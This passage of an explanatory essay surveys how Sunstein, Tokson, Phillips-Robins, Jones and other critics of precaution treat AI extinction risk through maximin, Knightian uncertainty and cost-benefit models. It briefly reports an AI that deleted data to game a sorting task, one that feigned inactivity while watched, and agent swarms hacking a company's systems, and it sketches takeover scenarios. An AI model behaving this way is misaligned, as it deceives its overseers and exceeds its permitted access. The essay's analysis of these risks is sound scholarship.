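# How cost-benefit and libertarian critics of precaution have classified AI extinction risk since 2023

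## Why critics of precaution make an exception for catastrophe

The precautionary principle is the rule that governments should restrict an activity that may cause serious harm, even if nobody has proved that it will. The principle has roots in German environmental policy of the 1970s, and the European Union's treaties base environmental policy on it. Many economists, legal scholars and advocates of free innovation reject it. Most of them still make a catastrophe exception, accepting strong precautions in advance against a small class of dangers such as a large asteroid or an engineered pandemic. Since 2023 they have had to say whether this exception covers AI extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans.

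### The principle and the objection to it

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. Under a weak version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued a much stronger version in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity rather than on the public.

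Critics mostly target the strong version of the precautionary principle. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all", because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A rule against all unproven risks therefore forbids a new technology, the regulation that would stop it, and everything in between. Sunstein argued that people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They feel a loss from something new more sharply than a benefit they never received, and they tend to assume that nature is benign.

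One example is golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, judged it a cost-efficient way to reduce the health costs of vitamin A deficiency, but India did not allow it. Justus Wesseler told Wageningen University's magazine, Resource (2015), that India had lost 1.4 million life years over ten years as a result, with children as most of the victims. The figure comes from an economic model and has been disputed. In a reply to critics, *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) maintained that misguided regulation had led to the loss of millions of healthy life years. Even if the true figure is much lower, the objection to the precautionary principle still holds, because it requires only that the cautious choice had victims too.

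The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had attacked precaution on different grounds in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He called the precautionary demand "trial without error" and argued that if people may not act until they know the outcome, they can never act. Societies become safer by trying things, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it, so a rule that makes trials harder also preserves old hazards that new inventions would have removed. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, used Wildavsky's argument against a Hawaii bill that wrote the precautionary principle into AI law by name. The bill's drafters wanted developers to give affirmative proof of safety, and wanted substantial possible risks to be regulated even where the evidence was "speculative".

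Critics who argue this way usually prefer resilience, which means coping with harms through wealth, adaptation and repair rather than preventing them by regulation. Many also favour permissionless innovation, a default policy under which people may develop and sell new technology without prior approval and society deals with harms as they appear.

### What earns a danger an exception

People can learn from a mistake only if some of them survive it. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh observed that "most of economics is about recoverable mistakes". Recessions end, and countries rebuild after wars. In the standard formula for social welfare, Leigh multiplies the wellbeing of each period by a survival term, which equals one while humanity exists and zero from extinction onward. An ordinary disaster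 lowers wellbeing for some years, but extinction reduces it to zero in every later period, and no amount of wealth or adaptability can restore it.

The critics' own argument does not cover cases where resilience fails. Sunstein allowed for such cases in 2003, in the same article in which he called the strong precautionary principle paralysing. He granted that it makes sense to spend money to guard against a small chance of disaster, much as people buy insurance, and gave the high cost of preventing terrorist attacks as an example.

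An exception without limits would bring the whole principle back, since almost any technology has an imaginable route to disaster. Critics who keep one therefore attach conditions, and five of them recur:

- Size: the harm would reach a large part of humanity or all of it.
- Irreversibility: nobody could repair the damage afterwards.
- Probability: the danger is likely enough, or at least credible enough, to deserve a response.
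- Immediacy: it may arrive before people have time to learn more and react.
- The cost of acting: the precaution does not itself destroy too much of value or create dangers of its own.

Extinction meets the conditions of size and irreversibility by definition, so critics argue about the other three. The probability condition guards against Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss is used to justify a large sacrifice. Immediacy matters because waiting is often sensible. Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that evidence can turn a danger of unknown probability into a calculable one, though people can also die during the wait. The last condition, the downside of acting, raises the golden rice problem again on a larger scale. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people will die of those diseases during a pause.

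### Choosing with and without probabilities

How probable a catastrophe must be to justify precaution depends on the decision rule. The most familiar rule uses expected value, the average of a choice's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Cost-benefit analysis applies this rule to policies, usually measuring outcomes in money.

Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that shows the method's uses and limits. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Suppose the chooser counts the bullet as a loss of $10 million and the slap as nothing. If the chance of the bullet is one in a million, its expected cost is $10, so A is worth about $90 and beats B even if B's $50 is certain. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $1,000, so A is worth about minus $900 and the chooser should take B. If B's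 $50 is certain, B becomes the better choice once the chance of the bullet exceeds roughly one in 200,000.

Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them, so they cannot calculate the sum above. Often the ignorance is only partial, and then the method may still work. Someone who knows only that the chance of the bullet is below one in a million should take A, because A is the better choice at every probability in that range. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. If the probability has no known bounds, the chooser needs a different rule.

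Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under maximin, the chooser takes B because a slap is better than a bullet. The choice doesn't depend on probabilities or on what the chooser gives up, so it would still be B if option A offered $100 million instead of $100.

For that reason Gardiner, drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, confined the rule to cases where the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about the gains he forgoes, and faces a worst outcome he could hardly accept. The threat must also be realistic. Even Sunstein, who in *Maximin* (2020) judged the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, found four situations in which it is attractive. The requirement about forgone gains is the difficult one to meet for AI, because few people on either side think the possible benefits of advanced AI resemble Gardiner's $100.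 Anyone who wants to apply maximin to AI has to explain why those benefits should not count for more.

### AI before and after 2023

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, had already listed "superintelligent robots" that might kill or enslave people among the dangers in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He argued that cost-benefit analysis could handle even dangers to the whole species, including those whose probability experts could estimate only within a wide range.

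Posner did no calculations for superintelligent machines. Parson (2007) recounts in *The Big One* that Posner quickly set them aside because they would need decades of scientific advance, and fully analyzed asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. The blogger Peter (2005), in *Catastrophe*, was disappointed at how little attention AI received, and guessed that Posner saw it as an engineering problem that better laws would not solve.

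The expected loss under Posner's method depends heavily on the probability assigned to the catastrophe. He priced human extinction at $600 trillion and considered, among other cases, a hypothetical particle accelerator accident that sets off a chain reaction and crushes the Earth into a small sphere. Parson reports that a team at the European laboratory CERN put the chance at no more than one in 500 million a year, while a team at Brookhaven, the American laboratory that ran the accelerator, put its main upper bound at one in 500,000. At Posner's price, the first bound implies an expected loss of up to $1.2 million a year and the second up to $1.2 billion. The physicists could use the Moon's survival of similar natural collisions throughout its history as evidence, but there is no comparable record for AI.

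Some libertarians thought the whole exercise absurd. *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours*, a 2006 review in Mises Daily, ridiculed the $600 trillion figure and held that the state was a greater threat to human life than anything on Posner's list. Yet the reviewer said in a footnote that probably nobody should be free to expose the Earth to a one in 100 billion chance of obliteration, because the harm cannot be confined to people who consented. Posner's figure implies a cost of $6,000 for that risk, which the benefits of almost any useful experiment would exceed. A libertarian who reasons from consent can thus be much stricter about extinction than an economist who weighs costs and benefits.

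Two public appeals in 2023 made AI a serious candidate for the exception. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, now more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They wanted developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable.

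That is close to the Wingspread burden of proof, and a critic of the strong principle could reject the letter for that reason alone, without taking a view on extinction. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter's main text, although the signatories did warn of nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and of losing control of civilisation.

The second appeal was harder to dismiss in this way. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the technology. The statement contains no policy, probability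 or date, but it places AI beside dangers that many critics of precaution already treated as exceptions. The signatures are evidence that informed people took the danger seriously, though not of how large it is.

Critics have since reached four verdicts on AI extinction risk. A writer places it inside the exception if he accepts that it already justifies strong precautions in advance. He places it outside if he allows such precautions against some catastrophes but thinks this one does not qualify, for instance because it is too speculative. He places it inside on conditions if he would accept strong precautions if a further requirement were met, such as a demonstration of the danger or a real inability to assign probabilities.

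The remaining verdict, "no exception used", covers writers who reach a conclusion about AI without appealing to any special class of catastrophes. Among them, an economist may find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports enormous spending on safety, while a commentator may think the argument for extinction risk is too weak to need a special rule. None of the four verdicts settles what a government should do, since a writer can place AI extinction risk inside the exception and still oppose a particular law because he expects it to fail.

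## Cass Sunstein: strong measures against AI can be reasonable when probabilities are unknown

Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has long criticized the precautionary principle, but for most of that time he has made an exception for catastrophe. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed an anti-catastrophe principle for potentially catastrophic dangers whose probabilities are unknown. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argued that governments may need to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, when officials lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic.

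Sunstein brought AI into this argument in his essay on Knightian uncertainty, which *Behavioural Public Policy* accepted on 22 October 2024 and published that year. Much of it reworks his 2020 article on maximin. Early in the essay, he cites the Center for AI Safety's statement as a sign that some people think AI poses an uncertain risk of extinction, and he asks what the right response would be if they are correct. In a note at the start, he describes the closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

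### Why maximin is usually a bad rule

Sunstein's basic objection to maximin is that it leads people to spend too much on the wrong dangers. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards whose probabilities are unknown. It also faces the same number of hazards that would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities between 1% and 90%. The society can remove any of these hazards, but each is expensive to remove. If it follows maximin, it spends its money on the potential catastrophes, and removing even one may leave it with nothing to prevent an extremely bad event that is 90% likely.

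In 2020, Sunstein described four situations in which he finds the maximin rule attractive. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend removing the danger, because the worst outcome is either fairly likely or so bad that even a tiny chance of it is a large expected loss. In the third, the probabilities have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme outcomes are much more common than they would be on a bell curve. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown and maximin might settle a choice that an expected-value calculation cannot.

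### Four objections to using it even then

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, from weakest to strongest. He largely accepts two, that the usual argument for the rule is trivial and that real Knightian uncertainty is rare. He rejects the other two, that the rule assumes infinite risk aversion and that Knightian uncertainty does not exist.

The charge of triviality concerns Gardiner's requirement that the chooser care little about the gains they give up. Sunstein calls such a choice a "negative freeroll", in which people can lose but cannot really gain. In *Freerolls and binds*, Duke and Sunstein (2022) recommended the poker term "freeroll" to policymakers who lack information. People don't need a theory to reject a negative freeroll. If they can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should pay it. But disputed policies are rarely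 like that, and Sunstein gives AI as an example. Eliminating its worst cases, he writes, would also forfeit "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". The rule matters in practice only if regulators should follow it when doing so requires substantial sacrifices, and he thinks this is "not obviously right".

Economists first argued against Rawls that maximin implies infinite risk aversion. Suppose option A offers a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of something terrible, while option B offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Under maximin people choose B, which seems mad. Sunstein replies that nobody recommends maximin for cases like this, where the probabilities are known. He makes a concession only for bounded uncertainty. If regulators know that the chance of disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%,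 an unqualified maximin rule could commit them to removing a danger that is small even at the top of that range.

Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal what they expect. Sunstein accepts that choices reveal expectations but denies that this makes the expectations worth anything. An observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. Similarly, a person's choice to draw from an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions gives no information about what is in the urn. He then asks how likely AI is to produce "horrific harm" within 50 years, offers 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as possible answers, and sees no basis for choosing among them.

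Sunstein mostly concedes that regulators rarely face unknown probabilities. Those who oversee food safety or air pollution deal with repeated events and can count them. For many other problems, regulators can at least state a range, such as a chance of catastrophe between 1% and 5%. "Fair enough", Sunstein writes, but exotic cases do arise, and "we are living with some of them".

Sunstein does not say whether AI is one of them, and his question about the next 50 years does not settle it. Someone who cannot choose between 10% and 60% may still be confident that the chance is above one in a million, which is bounded uncertainty under Sunstein's own distinction. The bounds matter because he has a method for cases that have them.

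### Where break-even analysis stops working

The method is break-even analysis, in which a regulator checks whether a policy's benefits would exceed its costs at every point in the range of possible results. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The government should adopt the rule even without knowing where in that range the benefits will fall, because the worst result is still a net gain of $50 million.

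Sunstein's other example is a new technology such as fracking or "certain uses of artificial intelligence". Its costs are $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion. Society would gain between $100 million and $499.5 billion, so a ban would be a mistake whatever the probabilities are.

Both answers are easy because the benefits exceed the costs throughout the ranges. Sunstein then widens them. A technology's costs may be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, or far more if they include human extinction, and its benefits anywhere from zero to $900 billion, or perhaps $2 trillion. Allowing it could therefore bring a huge gain or a ruinous loss. Sunstein concludes that break-even analysis cannot solve the problem if nobody can assign probabilities to any of the outcomes in these ranges.

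Posner's $600 trillion price for extinction illustrates the failure. Suppose a technology is certain to bring $2 trillion in benefits but may also kill everyone. The expected loss equals the benefit when the chance of extinction is one in 300. A regulator can permit the technology if she knows the chance is below one in 1,000, or forbid it if she knows the chance is above one in 100. But if the chance could be one in 30 or one in 30,000, the expected loss could be $20 trillion or $20 billion, and the break-even point doesn't help her decide.

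Sunstein rejects as arbitrary the idea that possibilities should be treated as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Under this rule, the probability of extinction depends on how the possibilities are listed. It is one half if they are "extinction" and "no extinction", but one third if "no extinction" is divided into prosperity and stagnation, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

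Sunstein is equally wary of reasoning that AI will be harmless because past inventions caused no horrific harm. The economist John Maynard Keynes had described this overreliance on the past as one of several polite techniques that collapse when "we know very little about the future".

### How much worse, and at what price

When probabilities are unknown, Sunstein asks how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. He takes both questions from the social theorist Jon Elster. Officials can often answer them roughly even when they have no idea how likely the outcomes are. They need to judge how much worse one outcome is than another, because ranking the outcomes from best to worst is not enough.

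Suppose one option could turn out anywhere from −5 to 10, and another anywhere from −6 to 15. People who follow maximin choose the first because its worst outcome is less bad. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but silly if nobody would notice it and 15 is much better than 10. In Sunstein's regulatory example, a new technology may yield $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. A regulator who followed maximin would ban it. Sunstein would consider the opposite rule here, maximax, under which people choose the option with the best possible outcome.

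His two questions produce four kinds of case:

| | Avoiding the worst case costs little | Avoiding the worst case costs a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| **The worst case is far worse than the alternative** | Take the precaution, as in Gardiner's choice between a bullet and a slap | No simple rule |
| **The worst case is only slightly worse** | The choice hardly matters | Accept the risk, as with the technology that may lose $10 million |

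Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense in the top left of the table, where the worst cases are far apart, the possible gains are similar and the precaution does not cause very large losses. Advanced AI, as he describes it, belongs in the top right. If at best it cures most diseases and at worst it kills everyone, a follower of maximin would refuse to build it and a follower of maximax would build it at once. Sunstein's questions do not settle the choice, because the worst case could hardly be worse and the benefits lost by avoiding it could hardly be larger.

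Sunstein concedes that nobody can defend a simple rule in the hardest cases, and that "nothing in decision theory can specify that judgment". His own judgment is that "it is reasonable to take strong protective measures" when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn". He names AI as an example, alongside pandemics and climate change. He adds that such measures will help people sleep better, and he accepts that some of them may prove unnecessary.

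That puts AI extinction risk inside the exception only if people cannot assign probabilities to the danger and waiting is unwise. Sunstein supports the first condition with the rhetorical question about the next 50 years. He offers no argument specific to AI for the second, and he has already conceded that officials will rarely be able to calculate the costs and benefits of delay, because the calculation requires the information they would be waiting for. He claims only that strong measures are "reasonable", which allows that someone else could reasonably decline them.

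Sunstein's remark about extraordinary gains is compatible with his support for strong measures, since extinction would end the gains too. Eliminating the worst case altogether would forfeit them, because it might mean never building the most capable AI systems. Testing, licensing or an emergency power to halt a dangerous project would sacrifice much less. Even a long pause would delay most of the gains rather than destroy them, although people who died in the meantime would never receive them.

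In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) advise governments to avoid overregulation for now while building up their capacity to act. They argue that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. If they are right, at least those policies belong in the top left of the table, and people who otherwise disagree about AI could support them. The difficulty returns if such policies are not enough.

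Sunstein himself gives a historical reason for caution about his conclusion. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, and Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein observes that both examples now "look badly out of date". Gardiner and Elster were applying the rule to new technologies whose dangers seemed impossible to quantify, as AI's dangers do to many people today.

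### A stronger case for maximin, and its weak point

A month before Sunstein's essay, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, took a firmer position in an article for Lawfare, a site about law and national security. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) called AI "a prime example" of a technology that warrants a maximin strategy. He was responding to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. They started from the principle that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objected that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws.

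Sunstein's positive argument begins with a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He accepts that the figure is a best guess. But governments already act on rough guesses about pandemics and climate change, and he thinks it would be perverse to ignore the people who know the technology best until they can give a precise estimate.

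Tokson also argues that the guesses have some basis. He breaks extinction into three steps: people build AI more capable than themselves, it doesn't share their goals, and it fatally displaces them. Each step has precedents. AI systems already beat people at chess and Go. One system, trained to sort data quickly, found that deleting the data was fastest, and another pretended to be inactive while researchers were watching it. As for displacement, other species have been going extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. Someone estimating the risk can assign a probability to each step, given the ones before it, and multiply the three.

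This second argument is hard to reconcile with the first, because if experts can estimate the risk, a regulator doesn't need a rule for cases where the probabilities are unknown. A 10% chance of extinction would justify very strong measures under ordinary expected-value reasoning, unless the benefits at stake were also enormous.

Multiplying rough guesses still produces a useful range. Suppose, for illustration, that an estimator puts each of Tokson's steps between 20% and 80%. The product then lies between 0.8% and about 51%. That range is enormous, but it has a lower bound, so Sunstein's break-even method works again. At Posner's price for extinction, a technology worth $2 trillion has a break-even chance of one in 300, or about 0.33%, so it fails at every point in the range. If the technology is worth $60 trillion, the break-even chance rises to 10%, which falls inside the range, and the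 method can't settle the regulator's decision. Whether a regulator needs a special rule for ignorance can therefore depend on the size of AI's benefits.

Tokson says little about those benefits. He grants that regulation might be unjustified if they outweigh the harms, but he never tries to show that they do not. Sunstein found that part of the case for maximin the hardest to defend.

### Whether officials can refuse to give a number

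The most direct challenge to Sunstein's position came two years before his essay, in a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022). Phillips-Robins proposed new guidance for American agencies on catastrophes, including those caused by AI, that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He wanted agencies to use cost-benefit analysis and rejected the precautionary principle, including maximin. He also called "deep uncertainty", another name for Knightian uncertainty, an incoherent concept in practical policymaking.

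His argument builds on Friedman's and on the Dutch book argument from decision theory. Suppose somebody pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. He has spent $1.20 to collect $1, so he will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. To avoid such traps, he must assign probabilities and keep them consistent. The usual reply is that a sensible person can decline to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that a policymaker cannot, because doing nothing is also a policy, and society suffers if it is the wrong one.

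Sunstein's Labrador example is a fair answer to half of this argument, because having to choose does not make the probabilities implied by officials' choices reliable. But Phillips-Robins thinks weak estimates are a reason to make better ones. Asking for an estimate is also useful even when the estimate is poor. A regulator who permits the $2 trillion technology described above is acting as if the chance of extinction were below one in 300, and requiring him to write that down lets other people question his evidence for it.

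Phillips-Robins also objects to restricting maximin to realistic threats. Without such a limit, regulators would have to reject a drug that saves thousands of lives because of a 0.001% chance that its trials missed a serious long-term problem. But they can't decide which threats are realistic without judging how probable they are, and if they can do that, they might as well do the cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein concedes in a footnote that if people can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic, they must be able to assign some probabilities after all.

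Another of his objections is, if anything, more damaging to Tokson than to Sunstein. Maximin can't help an official choose among policies for a possible pandemic, because every policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome. The same is true of AI. Tokson praised SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, as a small step in the right direction. The bill might have made extinction less likely, but extinction would have remained possible with or without it, so maximin, strictly applied, ranks passing and rejecting it equally. To prefer the bill, Tokson has to make at least a rough cost-benefit judgment that it lowers the probability of disaster by enough to justify its cost.

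Sunstein partly avoids this because he defends "strong protective measures" as a matter of judgment rather than a requirement of maximin. As a result, he can't say how strong the measures should be.

Phillips-Robins also thinks quantitative analysis has limits, partly because of fat tails. The largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 share index between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%, whereas the expected record under a bell curve with the same average and spread would be about 16%. Analysts who assume a bell curve will underestimate disasters just as badly. Allowing for fat tails can create the opposite problem. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain common assumptions the expected cost of a catastrophe becomes infinite, which implies that society should spend almost everything it has to prevent one. Capping the loss at the value of human survival avoids the infinity, but the answer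 then depends heavily on the value chosen for the cap.

He also worries about Pascal's mugging, so he would trust an estimate less as the claimed payoff grows. A claim that a policy would save ten lives is easy to believe, while a claim that it would save billions suggests a mistake. He therefore wants agencies to accompany their calculations with a plausible explanation, in words, of why the policy would work. But he does not want them to ignore a danger merely because it falls below an arbitrary threshold. He proposes that each relevant agency report annually on the catastrophic risks in its field, with expert estimates of their probability and size.

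Applying this to AI would give a government more guidance than Sunstein's essay does, because officials would have to publish a range and revise it as evidence came in. Others have since tried to supply numbers. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. The economist Charles Jones has attempted the kind of calculation that Sunstein doubts anyone can do. Both approaches still face the problem Sunstein identified, that a precise figure for an unprecedented event may be little more than a guess.

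### The commission Sunstein proposed in 2026

For a while after the essay, Sunstein wrote about other questions in AI. In December 2025 he discussed his book *Imperfect Oracle* on the Scaling Laws podcast, in the episode *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do* (2025). The book is about when people should trust algorithms over their own judgment, and one of its themes is that AI cannot predict things like revolutions and cultural hits.

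By autumn 2026, ordinary voters were discussing the dangers of AI. That July, swarms of autonomous agents made by OpenAI had hacked into another company's systems. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) describes a September meeting in suburban New Jersey where his neighbours questioned their representative in Congress about self-improving machines taking over the world. Barrett, however, regards AI executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection.

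Sunstein (2026) wrote in *The AI Regulatory Commission* on 11 September that the United States needs a new agency for AI "and it needs it now", because of current risks and growing public concern. He would give the commission powers to investigate, to demand regular reports from AI companies, to make rules and to impose civil penalties. It might have to report on the dangers within 90 days of its creation. He left open whether it should license AI systems or developers, and called all his design notes preliminary and tentative.

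Two of the notes resemble the structure of his 2024 essay. The commission might generally have to consider costs and benefits when making ordinary rules. Separately, it should have explicit authority to issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", probably with court review. The "or" would let the commission act against a catastrophe that was not yet close. This is roughly what a catastrophe exception to cost-benefit analysis would look like in a statute, but Sunstein does not present it that way. The post does not mention extinction, maximin or unknown probabilities, and it would be a mistake to read it as a finding that AI has met the conditions he set out in 2024.

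Six days later, in *AI Regulation and the China Question*, Sunstein (2026) addressed the objection that America should not regulate AI unless China does too. He replied that much regulation prevents harm at home whatever other countries do, and that nobody would suspend the Clean Air Act until China passed one. Even with greenhouse gases, where the harm crosses borders, he argued that a country benefits from its own cuts and may spur others to follow. He concluded that an AI commission is a good idea if it can protect against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests. He warned that a rule meant to stop AI from launching cyberattacks might also hold back the AI that would defend against them.

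A reader, Matt Reardon, objected in a comment that extinction does not fit this pattern. He argued that people worried about existential risk want rules strong enough to make them feel secure, and that such rules would restrain the same work that might win the race for whoever finishes it. He thought this was very different from emissions policy, where the trade-offs are better understood.

Reardon has identified a gap. Each ton of carbon that America does not emit reduces the damage a little, whatever China does. But if a single uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone, American restraint would remove only the part of the danger that comes from American companies. That part may be large, so acting alone could still be worthwhile. If strict rules let a less careful developer abroad take the lead, however, they could increase the total risk, and a commission that followed Sunstein's three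 conditions would then have to reject them. Sunstein agrees that an international agreement would be immensely important, but he does not say what the commission should do about extinction risk without one.

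## Charles Jones: an ordinary cost-benefit calculation that already justifies large spending

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, does not campaign against precaution, but he carried out the calculation that cost-benefit critics of the precautionary principle ask for. He weighed the gains from AI against the chance that it kills everyone, using the value that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. He made no exception for catastrophes, so his verdict is "no exception used".

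Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth, and how much they should spend to lower that risk. The risk he finds acceptable ranges from none to more than 90%, depending on the assumptions. He concludes that people should spend at least 1% of GDP a year in most cases, although that conclusion needs either a higher risk than he assumed or cheaper ways of reducing it.

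### Growth against a yearly chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposed that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that Americans have averaged for 150 years, but also brings a constant yearly chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. If people survive, their consumption stays forever at the level it has reached. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

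To weigh economic growth against the risk of death, Jones derives a dollar value for a year of life from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones divides $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left and gets $250,000 per year of life, about six times what the average American consumes in a year.

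Another year of AI is worth having as long as the growth exceeds the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so society should go ahead. But people value their lives more as they grow richer, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

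How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today. At a 1% risk of extinction each year, they would be accepting about a 33% chance of extinction over the 40 years.

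At a curvature of 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can lift. Extra wealth soon adds little, so people should stop much earlier. For a risk of 1% a year, Jones finds:

| Curvature | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

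If the risk is 2% a year, the first year of AI costs 12% of a year's consumption and gains only 10%, so society should never start, whichever of the three curvatures is right. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". At a curvature of 1, society should run AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not at all if it is 2%, but nobody has evidence that could distinguish the two.

### What changes if AI lengthens lives

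In his second model, Jones avoids the invented figures by calculating the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. In this model, AI poses that risk only once, when people adopt it. The approach resembles Sunstein's break-even analysis.

Jones considers two kinds of economic success. In one, AI raises growth to 10% a year. In the other, it delivers infinite consumption immediately. He then repeats both calculations on the assumption that AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are:

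| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because people soon approach the ceiling on utility. Longer lives justify much more, because an extra year of life does not lose its value the way an extra car does, and it directly offsets the years people might lose to extinction.

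In his later paper, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At a curvature of 2 or 3, a risk of that size is too high if AI brings only 10% growth, but well worth taking if AI also doubles lifespans. So even for someone who accepts the researchers' guesses, whether the risk is worth taking depends on how much AI would improve medicine.

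The higher cutoffs, however, depend on a doubtful comparison between AI now and no AI ever. Jones assumes that without AI the death rate stays at 1% permanently. If medicine would eventually make the same progress anyway, or if people could build AI later and more safely, refusing the gamble today only delays the benefits. The delay matters to people who would die during it, but that loss is far smaller than forgoing a permanent doubling of everyone's lifespan.

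Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extended the model to include such pauses. After finding an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden reported that pausing is the best choice under some assumptions.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, and anyone who agrees should set the cutoffs lower.

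### A stricter limit and a pro-growth reply

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached a far stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where "p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their account, doom requires that such an AI arrives and takes over society's main decisions, and that its goals either conflict with human welfare from the start or come to do so later, when nobody can correct them. If each of these four events has a 50% chance, the probability of doom is about 19%.

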